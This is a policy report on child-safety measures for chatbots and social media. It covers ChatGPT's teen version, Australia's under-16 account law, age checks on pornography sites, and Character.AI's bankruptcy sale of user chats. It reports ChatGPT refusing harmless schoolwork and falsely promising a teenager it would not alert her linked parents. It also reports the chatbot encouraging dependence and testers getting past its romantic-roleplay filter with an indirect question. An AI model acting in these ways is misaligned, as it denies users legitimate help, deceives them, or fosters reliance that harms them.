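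*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar unevenness in an earlier test, which used a child account to send prompts in seven risk areas. Parents received occasional alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but none about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware, though OpenAI had never offered alerts about malware. The researchers want OpenAI to widen the alerts. It is unclear whether this would help parents, who may start to ignore alerts if they get one about every dubious question. More worryingly, ChatGPT often refused harmless schoolwork, such as questions about anatomy or historical texts that quote slurs.

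### What the chatbot tells teenagers in a crisis

Most teenagers with no linked parent depend entirely on the chatbot's reply. The institute's psychiatrists picked out 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and testers sent them from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
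| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, the share of replies that named a hotline rose from 4% to 58% for substance use but fell from 63% to 3% for depression. Nearly every reply before the launch included a follow-up question, such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards.

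The teenage version may not have caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and September. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two explanations, because a change in the model should show up in both age groups. The institute's reviewers thought much of the advice was clinically sound, and in some areas better than before. They praised ChatGPT for refusing to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum calorie target or to help her hide her behaviour from her mother.

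ChatGPT was most consistent in refusing romantic or sexual roleplay. It refused every such request, but it had also done so before the launch, so this isn't evidence that the new version improved anything. Testers could still get it to answer as a romantic partner by asking whether it was cheating on them. This worked because the filter caught open advances, such as a wish to kiss it, but missed questions that assumed a relationship.

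The rules on friendship had hardly any visible effect, and most replies to 168 prompts about relationships and growing up were practically the same before and after. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." For companion AI, this is the most important failure in the test. Explicit sexual roleplay is relatively easy to recognise, and OpenAI had already blocked it. The warmth that makes a chatbot a companion is harder to recognise because it is part of ordinary replies.

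Time limits were simpler to get around. Teenagers could escape quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device, and study hours by deleting a short tag from their message. A teenager who registers as an adult may avoid the whole system. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about middle school and said outright that they were 13, but age prediction did not move any of the accounts to the teenage version in seven days.

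The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it rates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. It also belongs to an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing how many alerts it sends, how long they take and how many its reviewers reject.

### What happened on older services

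There is good evidence from older services that a company can announce a protective setting that doesn't work. A setting can also work without making any child safer, but the evidence on this is thin.

Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the ICO, counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap made for children's safety and privacy between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, the year companies had to start following the Children's Code. Other laws were on the way in the same years, so the changes can't all be attributed to the Code. Compliance also remained patchy. In 2024 the ICO reviewed how children sign up to 34 social media and video services and challenged 11 of them over default privacy, location settings or age checks.

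Instagram's Teen Accounts make teenagers' profiles private and limit messages and sensitive content. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked with academic researchers and child safety groups on an independent test of 47 of Instagram's safety tools. They found that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, nine worked with limitations and eight worked as described. Meta called the report misleading. The test did not measure whether the tools reduced harassment of teenagers or helped them sleep better.

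Compulsory limits on gaming provide rare evidence about behaviour. From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi and colleagues used national surveys to compare adolescents' internet use and sleep before and after the law took effect. They found that internet use fell too little to matter in practice, and the fall did not last. The law did not cover mobile games, which were becoming popular at the time. South Korea has since abolished the law.

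China went much further in 2019, when it limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on holidays. Zendle and colleagues examined 7 billion hours of play, recorded by the software company Unity, and found no sign that heavy gaming had become less common. After the rules, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, an increase the researchers considered too small to be meaningful. But the records did not show players' ages, so the study could have missed a large drop among minors if they were a small share of heavy players.

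Both studies provide limited evidence about quiet hours on ChatGPT, which a parent chooses and can enforce in person. But they give reason not to assume that time limits reduce use. The gaming studies also examined what people did after the rule changed, which no study of chatbots for teenagers has yet done. Nobody has compared loneliness, self-harm or dependence among teenagers with and without a protected version.

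### Should a chatbot tell parents?

Alerts can help because a parent can do things that a chatbot can't, such as stay in the room or drive the teenager to a hospital. OpenAI introduced its alerts in September 2025 so that parents would know if something may be seriously wrong. An alert might have reached J.F.'s mother months before she searched his phone.

But alerts may stop teenagers from saying the things that would trigger them. A teenager who knows that a parent may be alerted can unlink the account, use another chatbot or keep quiet. OpenAI reduces this problem by withholding transcripts, and human review should reduce false alarms. No one seems to have studied how many teenagers would still hold back with a chatbot.

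The company could at least avoid misleading teenagers. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old character that it would not contact her parents, although her account was linked to theirs and alerts were on. If a teenager confides in a chatbot because of such a promise and her parents are then alerted, she has good reason not to confide in it again.

For some teenagers, an alert to a parent is dangerous. Amara, one of the institute's test characters, is a 14-year-old whose mother is dead and who lives with an abusive father. During the test she warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counts the missing alert as a failure, but for a real girl in her position, a message to her father might have been the worst response available. A gay teenager with hostile parents faces a milder version of the same risk, since even a short alert may lead them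 to ask what he was discussing.

Linking is voluntary and most parents are not abusive, but an abusive parent is the kind most likely to insist on linking. It would be better to let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive the alert instead of or alongside a parent. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already lets users aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) choose someone the company can notify about a serious suicide risk. It is odd to give teenagers less choice than adults about who gets the alert, when they already have less control over who looks after them.

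### The eighteenth birthday

OpenAI notifies the user and any linked parent about a week before it moves an account to the adult version. When the account moves, OpenAI switches off the teenage protections, ends the parental link and stops the alerts, according to its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The user can turn "Reduce sensitive content" back on, though this does not restore every protection, and can link to a parent again if both agree.

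Some age cutoff is unavoidable for protections that limit a person's freedom. Adults are entitled to read erotica and to set their own bedtimes without a parent's control. But many of the features for teenagers don't limit freedom, and it is hard to find a reason to withhold those from adults.

| Teenage feature | Is there a reason to treat adults differently? |
|---|---|
| Filter on sexual, romantic and violent roleplay | Yes. Adults may want this material, so the filter should be optional |
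| No claims to have feelings | Partly. An adult may choose a fiction in which the character has feelings |
| No encouragement of emotional dependence | No. Adults don't benefit from a chatbot that tries to make them dependent |
| Quiet hours | Only in who sets them. An adult should be able to impose them on themselves |
| Alerts to another person | Only in consent. The adult should choose whether to have them and who receives them |
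| Reminders about sensitive images | No |

OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence is the clearest example of a protection for teenagers that would also benefit adults. A lonely man of 45 has as much reason as a 15-year-old to want a chatbot that doesn't discourage him from seeing friends. Adults are usually treated differently on the grounds that they can look after themselves, which justifies giving them a choice but not a worse default.

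OpenAI could keep some features on after a user turns 18 until the user turns them off. The current default, which ends them at 18, is hardest on users who are already ill. If a girl's parents received alerts about her eating disorder when she was 17, those alerts stop on her eighteenth birthday, and Trusted Contact does not replace them because it covers only suicide. She can invite her parents to link again, but someone hiding an eating disorder is unlikely to do so.

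## What age limits changed on social media and pornography sites

Minors affected by an age limit can stop using the service, stay on it anyway or go somewhere else. No study appears to have followed minors who lost access to a companion chatbot, so the closest evidence comes from social media and pornography sites. Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in December 2025, and the UK and half of US states require age checks on pornography sites. The Australian limit has so far reduced use only slightly, mostly because platforms did not enforce it. The pornography laws greatly reduced use of the sites that complied, but many users seem to have moved to sites that did not.

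### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. The country's online safety regulator considers ten platforms to be covered by the law, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook. The law does not penalise children or their parents. It restricts only accounts, so a 13-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in.

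The regulator is evaluating the law over two years with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), come from 803 children aged 10 to 15. The children and their parents answered one survey just before the law took effect and another in March or April 2026.

| Share of children who | Before | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
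| Used any restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Held a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Used YouTube | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Held a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Used TikTok | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Held a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Used Snapchat | 31.5% | 27.9% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth. Snapchat was the only platform whose use fell by a statistically significant amount. Of the 803 children, 20% used the platforms without an account both before and after the law. Another 13% had an account before the law and none afterwards, but about three quarters of them kept using the platforms without one. Only about 24 children, or 3% of the total, went from having an account to using no restricted platform.

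Children also said they used social media as often as before, with about three in five using it at least daily. The share who used messaging services daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who used Pinterest, which the law does not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although Reddit is one of the restricted platforms. The use of AI chatbots, assistants and companions did not change significantly.

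eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress, and 65.4% of the children said the law had had no impact on them. This is what we should expect when hardly anyone has stopped using the platforms, so it tells us almost nothing about whether leaving social media would help.

The survey also had no comparison group. The first round ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time, which could explain some of the changes in how children spent their time. The children were a few months older in the second round, and account ownership normally rises with age, so the law's effect may have been slightly larger than the survey measured.

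### Why so many accounts survived

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account why they had been able to keep it. They could give several reasons.

| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They got round the check in some other way | 12.0% |
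| A parent helped them get round it | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a virtual private network (VPN) | 7.4% |

Children's accounts survived more often because platforms didn't act than because children found ways around the checks. Few children used a VPN, perhaps because few needed one. The evasion rates in this table come from a period of weak enforcement and would probably rise if platforms started to check everyone.

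Stricter checks would not catch every child either. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a survey by the market research company Pureprofile in which only 31% of children had ever had a face scan to check their age. Close to half of those children said they had passed as older than 16. This is predictable, because face scans are least reliable for people near the age limit.

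An earlier survey by the regulator made the law look more effective because it asked parents rather than children. Parents can report only the accounts they know about, and they now seem to know about fewer. Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. If parents' knowledge of accounts declined in the same way, they would have reported that account ownership fell from 40% of children to 28%, a drop of three tenths, while the children's own answers show a drop of a fifth. Parents are also unlikely to know about new accounts, and 5% of the children had an account after the law but not before.

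Children may have started to hide their use, or parents may have assumed that the law was working. eSafety also suggests that news coverage had made parents unusually attentive just before the law took effect. Parents who do not know that their child is on a platform are less able to help when something goes wrong there. A ban on companion AI could also leave parents less aware of what their children are using, because teenagers who are breaking a rule have more reason to hide it.

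### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) has the most rigorous design so far, though not the most informative result. It uses regression discontinuity, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it. A girl aged 15 years and 11 months is much like a girl aged 16 years and one month, except that the law restricts only the younger one. If the law works, a graph of social media use against age should therefore jump at 16. The researchers fit one line to the teenagers under 16 and another to those over 16, extend both lines to the sixteenth birthday, and treat the gap between them as the effect of the law.

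Barnes and colleagues surveyed 436 teenagers before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. The estimated gap in daily social media use was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The estimated gap in time spent was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 6, and its interval also included zero. Barnes and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the law reduced use, but their results are compatible with almost any effect, including a very large one.

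The study was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. When planning the study, Barnes and colleagues calculated that 450 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, such as 90% on one side of the cutoff and 45% on the other. Very few public policies halve a popular habit in three months. A law that cut daily use by 10 points would still be worth having, but this study would almost certainly have missed its effect.

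In practice the study had even less power than planned. The power calculation assumed that every participant would be within two years of the cutoff, but 139 of the 436 were only 12 or 13 at follow-up. For daily use, the analysis kept only teenagers within 225 days of their sixteenth birthday, which left 49 below the limit and 38 above it. Simply comparing two groups that size would give a margin of error of about 17 points if 80% of them use social media daily. Extending two fitted lines to a single point adds much more uncertainty. With an interval as wide as theirs, the researchers would probably have missed the 45-point difference too.

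Australian teenagers can also get a learner's driving licence at 16, which is the age of consent in most states. Any jump at 16 could partly reflect these changes.

The simple before-and-after figures are weak evidence of a modest effect. Daily use of the restricted platforms fell from 77% to 65% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and from 89% to 85% among those aged 16 or over. The fall was eight points larger in the younger group, which the law covers. Daily use of any social media fell from 78% to 69% in the younger group and rose from 80% to 89% in the older one, a difference of 18 points between the two changes. Barnes and colleagues reported these figures only as description and did not test the differences between the groups.

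The study also asked teenagers whether they had switched to other activities. Depending on the age group, 23% to 40% said they had spent less time with AI companions since the law began, while 8% to 12% said they had spent more. These ranges include older teenagers, whom the law does not restrict, so the law is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. Like eSafety's survey, the study found no sign that the limit on social media pushed children towards companion chatbots. But this is weak evidence, because at least 86% of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms and so had little extra time to spend on chatbots.

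Under-16s reported similar methods of access to those in the regulator's survey. More than half of those still on the platforms used their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, 9% to 29% used someone else's, and only 2% to 3% used a VPN or a similar service.

### Whether friends hold each other in place

A survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, conducted in March and April 2026, gives a social explanation for the small effect. Only about 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the age limit. Most of this age group thought their peers were still on the platforms, and most found the restriction easy to get around. Those who stayed usually gave social reasons, such as friends who were still there and fear of missing out. Those who complied said they were more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends.

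The researchers then asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves. The average answer was about three quarters. The researchers combined these answers with what teenagers believed about their peers, and estimated that compliance would sustain itself at only about 18%, the level at which the share of teenagers willing to comply equals the share who already do.

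If this is right, compliance will fall from 27% unless enforcement changes. Suppose that 27 teenagers in 100 comply but only 22 are content to do so when so few others have joined them. The other five go back to the platforms, which makes complying less attractive to the remaining 22, and some of those go back as well. The decline stops at about 18, who would comply even if most of their friends did not. (The figure of 22 is invented to show the mechanism.)

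The teenagers thought that those who complied were less popular than those who did not. This may make matters worse, because the people staying on the platforms would be those with the most influence over others. By contrast, research on young adults who gave up smoking found that well-connected people often quit together.

The argument relies on what teenagers say they would do in an imagined situation, which is a poor guide to what they will do. It also treats compliance as a choice, but teenagers have no choice when a platform deletes their accounts. If a platform removed most underage accounts at once, enough members of a group of friends could be off it for staying off to become normal.

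Children's perceptions of social media show small signs of changing. eSafety found that the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Both fell more than actual use did, so the changes may be due more to publicity about the law than to friends leaving the platforms.

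### Enforcement since the first results

The regulator collected six-month data in June and July 2026 but does not appear to have published the results. Its twelve-month survey runs through November and December, and Barnes and colleagues also planned a twelve-month follow-up for December. Pureprofile's survey, which AdNews reported in June, found that 78% of under-16s still used social media, close to the 81.5% in the regulator's three-month survey, though the two samples are not directly comparable. iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* reported that the companies have disputed how much can be concluded from these figures.

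The government responded in June by proposing to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and to let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October the maximum had reached A$109.2 million, and the regulator could also summon current and former employees for questioning, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Bloomberg interview with the communications minister, Anika Wells. Wells expected the regulator to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to the Federal Court. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the minister as saying that the regulator is "now using those powers to prepare her case".

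Days after the interview, Meta faced a class action in Australia over alleged harm to children (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*). Australia's highest court heard arguments against the social media age limit in early November (ABC News, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The twelve-month surveys will therefore probably take place before any platform has paid a fine under the law.

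### Pornography laws in American states

Pornography sites are a better test of what happens when a site complies. In January 2023, Louisiana became the first state to require them to check users' ages rather than take their word for it. The Supreme Court upheld one such state law by six votes to three in June 2025. By January 2026, 25 states had these laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

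Many large sites have responded to age-check laws by withdrawing from the places that passed them. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Aylo, which owns Pornhub, checks ages in Louisiana through the state's digital identity app but has blocked its sites in more than twenty other states. These blocks cut off adults as well as minors, as did Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia.

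In the most careful study of how users responded, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data and a method called synthetic control. For a state with a law, they combined data from states without one into a comparison whose earlier searches closely matched. The gap that opened between the two after the law took effect is the estimate of what the law did. Three months after the laws passed, the estimates were:

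| Searches for | Change |
|---|---|
| The largest pornography site that complied | −51% |
| The largest site that did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPN services | +23.6% |

The finding that people moved from one site to the other is fairly secure. Lang and colleagues planned the analysis in advance and got similar results when they repeated it under many different assumptions. They also checked that searches for these sites rise and fall with actual visits.

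The effect on total consumption is less clear. If both sites started with 50 searches, the two percentage changes would nearly cancel out, leaving about 25 and 74. If the complying site started with 70 searches and the other with 30, the total would fall from 100 to 79. If the shares were the other way round, it would rise to 118. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell, which is plausible where the complying site was the market leader, but users could also have moved to thousands of smaller sites.

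The study also has a serious gap because search data do not reveal anyone's age. Most people who look for pornography are adults, so adults who refused to show identification, or whom Aylo blocked, could account for nearly all of the movement between sites. A 14-year-old who cannot pass an age check has more reason than an adult to switch sites, but may also be less persistent. Nobody has measured what minors did, although legislators wrote the laws for them.

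### The British experience

The UK's Online Safety Act requires age checks on pornography sites. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to the sites fell by 30% to 50% after checks began, and contrast this with the small changes in Australia. They also cite reports that VPN subscriptions surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%.

Part of the 30% to 50% fall in British visits comes from VPN use, because a British visitor who uses a VPN appears to be abroad. The VPN figure may also sound larger than it is. If a company's daily sales go from 1,000 to 11,000, they have grown by 1,000%, but the 10,000 extra customers would be a tiny share of the people who visit pornography sites. Without the number of new VPN users and their ages, we can't say how much of the fall was a real drop in visits.

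Even so, a site that checks every visitor's age loses a large part of its audience, at least in the official count. The Australian platforms, by contrast, had to find children among existing accounts, and half of the children who kept an account said that nobody had asked about their age.

### Failure to implement and failure of the idea

Defenders of the Australian law can fairly reply that nobody has properly tried it yet. eSafety makes this argument, saying that the conditions the law needs to work do not yet exist. In the four-step product, most of the law's failure so far is in d, the share of minors the service identifies. The pornography laws did better at that step, because some sites checked everyone or shut everyone out, but they lost more of their effect at the next step, e, which covers evasion and substitution.

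By a rough calculation, better enforcement in Australia might double the fall in children's account ownership since the law began. About half of the children with accounts had not had to confirm their age. If the platforms checked all of them and removed half, about the rate at which face scans stopped children in Pureprofile's survey, account ownership would drop from 42% to about 32%. The total fall would then be about two fifths instead of one fifth, provided the children did not come back with new accounts.

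However, use would fall by less than account ownership, because most of the children who lost their accounts kept using the platforms without one. Better age checks cannot fix this, since Parliament chose to restrict accounts and not viewing. The law's supporters can argue that a child without an account still avoids some harms, such as messages from strangers and a feed based on her viewing history. They may be right, but then the law should be judged by those harms and not by time spent on the platforms.

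The argument that age limits failed because they were poorly implemented also gets weaker with time. Platforms lose users and revenue when they comply, and teenagers want to stay with their friends. Both problems were predictable before the law passed. If most 14-year-olds still have accounts after large fines and a court case, poor implementation will no longer be a convincing explanation, because a policy has to work given how companies and children actually behave.

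A law may do little for a 15-year-old who has used Instagram for years but still stop an 8-year-old from starting, and the early results can't show whether it will. Barnes and colleagues expect the greatest benefit among children who have not yet started, and think the full effects may take a decade to appear. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research that supports delay but suggests that parents and schools may matter just as much. Families that delay social media probably differ from others in many ways, so such research can't easily separate the effect of the delay from the effects of those differences.

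This argument has some force for companion AI because companion apps are newer than social media, so a larger share of today's children are not yet attached to one. A 12-year-old whom an age gate stops from starting has no habit to break, and she avoids the sudden loss that worried Meetali Jain when Character.AI ended open-ended chat.

### What carries over to companion AI

People mostly use companion AI alone, so the argument about friends should apply less. A teenager who leaves a companion app loses the companion, but she doesn't lose touch with everyone who stays, as she would if she left Snapchat. She therefore doesn't need three quarters of her classmates to leave with her. In this respect, an age gate on companion AI is more likely to work than the Australian law.

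The same privacy makes it harder to see when a companion ban is failing. A parent may notice a child messaging friends at dinner, and classmates know who is on TikTok, but a child can use a companion without anyone else knowing. Surveys of parents would be even less reliable for judging a companion ban than they were for the social media limit, and surveys of children would depend on their willingness to admit to something embarrassing.

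Accounts also matter more for companion AI. People can watch YouTube without an account, which is why so many Australian children could keep watching after losing theirs. Without an account, a companion usually has no memory of earlier conversations, and that memory is much of what makes it a companion. A rule that effectively removed minors' accounts could therefore end the relationship even if they could still use the chatbot without one.

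We should expect more evasion of age checks among users attached to a particular companion and more switching to other services among casual roleplayers, though nobody has tested this. A teenager who has confided in one character for six months cannot get the same shared history from a rival app, so she has less reason to switch than someone who wants pornography and finds one site much like another, and more reason to get back into the original service. Roleplay users who enjoy inventing new stories lose less by moving.

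Substitution is also more dangerous than it is for social media or pornography if the alternatives have weaker safeguards, as Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did in 2025. Whether a gate still helps depends on how many of the excluded minors move and how harmful the new service is. Let s be the share who move, h the share of harm avoided by those who don't, and k the harm per minor on the new service divided by the harm on the old one. For each unit of harm that the excluded minors would have suffered, the gate prevents (1 − s)h and adds s(k − 1). It reduces harm overall only if

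k < 1 + h(1 − s) / s

With h at 0.5, as in the earlier invented example, the limits are as follows.

| Share of excluded minors who move (s) | The gate does more harm than good if the new service is more than |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 times as harmful |
| 50% | 1.5 times as harmful |
| 75% | 1.2 times as harmful |

An age gate helps if few minors move to other services, even when those services are much worse, but if most minors move, slightly worse services are enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured s or k for companion AI, and the pornography studies can't be used to estimate them because they mix adults with minors and count searches or visits instead of people. A regulator could reduce both by applying the same rule to every service at once, as New York's law does, and by requiring small apps to adopt a crisis protocol before it drives more teenagers towards them.

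Age checks are harder to apply to models that people download and run on their own computers, because no company is there to check the user's age. One response is to check age on the device. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes a Californian proposal that would cover every operating system, including Linux, which volunteers and many small producers help build. It is unclear how such groups would comply. The paper also warns that governments might be tempted to ban open-source software or VPNs to make age checks effective. Companies use VPNs to connect their employees, so a VPN ban would affect far more people than the teenagers it was meant to stop.

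Current evasion rates do not justify going that far. Between 2% and 7% of the Australian children who stayed on restricted platforms used a VPN, depending on the survey. Far more kept an account without anyone checking their age. Lawmakers would gain more by making the large companion services and the small apps check ages properly than by pursuing the few teenagers who can run a model at home. Those few may include some of the most isolated and most attached users, and no company can notice their distress once they switch to a private model.

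## What age checks cost adults

A service has to check its adult users to find the minors among them. It may scan their faces, analyse their behaviour or ask for identity documents. Adults hold about nine in ten of Character.AI's American accounts, so most of the people it checks are adults it doesn't want to keep out. For most of them, the check takes less than a minute. A few lose access to their companion, and some may keep it but stop confiding in it.

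### Time, abandonment and wrong classifications

Time is the smallest burden, since a face scan usually takes 40 seconds or less. Losing the adults who refuse the check matters more. The closest evidence on how many refuse comes from pornography sites, where those that complied with age-check laws lost up to about half of their audience. Most visitors to these sites are adults, so adults probably account for much of the drop.

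But that figure overstates refusal because it counts adults whom Pornhub's owner blocked outright and British visitors who kept using the sites through a VPN. Users attached to one companion also have more reason to finish a check. A company can easily count the adults who start a check and give up, but no companion service appears to have published the number.

At an error rate of only 5%, a service of Character.AI's size would misclassify nearly a million adults as minors. How much this matters depends on what they use the chatbot for. An adult whom ChatGPT moves to its teenage version can still get help with a spreadsheet, but someone with a romantic companion may find that it no longer responds as a partner. Age checks may also keep misclassifying the same kinds of adults. OpenAI's system uses conversation topics and times of use to estimate age, so it may repeatedly misclassify an adult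 who keeps a student's hours and writes stories about school.

Adults can stop these age predictions by verifying their age, although OpenAI warns that verification is not available on every account. Those who can verify must choose between ongoing software analysis of their habits and a single check of their face or identity document.

### People without documents

OpenAI accepts many kinds of documents, including residency and work permits, and lets users cover the identification numbers. The document must still be valid and show a full name, a date of birth and a clear photo. People who cannot take a selfie can use a document instead.

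If a system offers both a face scan and a document check, it excludes only adults who fail both. A 45-year-old without ID will usually pass the face scan, but an 18-year-old without ID probably won't if the threshold is 25. So exclusion should be uncommon overall but concentrated among young adults who don't drive or travel. A service that accepted only documents would exclude far more people. Nobody seems to have counted how many users of companion AI fail both checks.

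The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, concludes that every existing way of establishing age has problems with accuracy or availability, and that none is enough alone. Offering several methods lets more adults through, but it also means more companies handle more kinds of personal data.

Other adults have documents but won't show them. EFF says undocumented immigrants, transgender people, survivors of abuse and political dissidents are among those who avoid systems that require identification. It says the GUARD Act would cut them off from chatbots entirely. If a face scan is enough to satisfy the Act, some of them could still use chatbots, but others have good reasons to avoid face scans too.

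### Anonymity and what people stop saying

EFF also argues that age verification makes it possible to link every conversation to a verified identity, but that depends on how the check is designed. OpenAI never sees the document a user shows to Persona. The chat service Discord says its age-check companies return only an age signal and cannot connect a person's documents to a Discord account. EFF's argument is stronger against repeated checks, which it says the original GUARD Act required, because a company would have to keep the sensitive data or collect it again each time.

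Many users are already identifiable. A woman who pays by card and has told her companion her name, employer and diagnosis reveals little more by proving that she is over 18. Someone who has used a false name and a spare email address gives up more privacy by submitting her passport photo, even if another company holds it for only a week.

What people will say depends on what they believe about the system. A man who thinks the company has linked his passport to his account may not mention his suicidal thoughts, even if Persona deleted the image days ago. This would matter a great deal for companion AI, because feeling heard seems to explain much of the relief lonely people get from it.

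No study appears to have measured whether age checks make adults less willing to confide in chatbots. Millions of people already do so through accounts linked to an email address or a bank card, which suggests that most would continue after an age check. Those who stop may be the people with the most stigmatised problems. A company could measure the effect by introducing the check for a random half of its users first and comparing how often each half raised sensitive subjects, but it would have to analyse their intimate conversations to do so.

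### The Discord breach

The risk to identity documents is easier to demonstrate. In September 2025, an attacker got into the systems of a company that handled customer service for Discord. In October, Discord said the attacker may have obtained photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

The breach shows the risk of appealing an age decision. Many people who appeal are adults wrongly judged to be minors, and submitting documents to correct the mistake exposed those documents to theft. A company that uses a very careful age-check provider can still have the images stolen if its support staff accept them by email or through a help desk.

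Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says that its current age-check companies were not involved in the incident and that it has dropped the customer service provider. It also says that face scans now run on the user's device and that the providers delete documents after reading the age. If this works as described, someone who broke into a provider's systems would find no face scans and few documents. Users still have to trust the company to handle their data as it says, as the people whose documents leaked did.

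### Character.AI's users and the bankruptcy sale

A company that fails can also expose its users by selling their data. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, as KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reported. Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

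Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.ai's technology, which left the app, the brand and the users' data, including their conversations, for another buyer. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the contract the company drew up for bidders.

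In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed a day earlier, to make the opening bid. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the signed contract did little for users. The contract called for a court order that would transfer the chats without asking anyone's consent and free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy, age checks and minors would lapse when the sale closed.

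A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected later that month because the sale covered all 21 million American accounts, including the 2.1 million registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists and doctors. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, plus a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. The buyer could have ignored deletion requests and resold the data.

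The states quoted a line from the company's privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company replied that the same policy allowed the transfer. Both readings are possible if the policy treats selling a whole business differently from selling data, as many privacy policies do, but few people who confided in a "therapist" will have thought about that distinction.

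In October, Judge Brendan Shannon declined to order the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on the users' data, but encouraged the company to consider one. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies appointed one on 18 November, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The following week, the judge accepted the opening bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

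Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The $10 million reported in November was the opening bid. The final bid was $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with its non-cash part, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million is a separate deal. As of 5 December the court had approved neither sale. It will hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to close both deals around the end of the month.

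### What the sale would transfer

After the states objected, the company changed an important term of the sale, or at least announced it only then. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18 or data associated with them. The buyer will still receive adults' accounts and chat histories.

| Record | Who collected it | Does it go to the buyer? |
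|---|---|---|
| Selfies and identity documents | Persona | The states did not list them among the data for sale |
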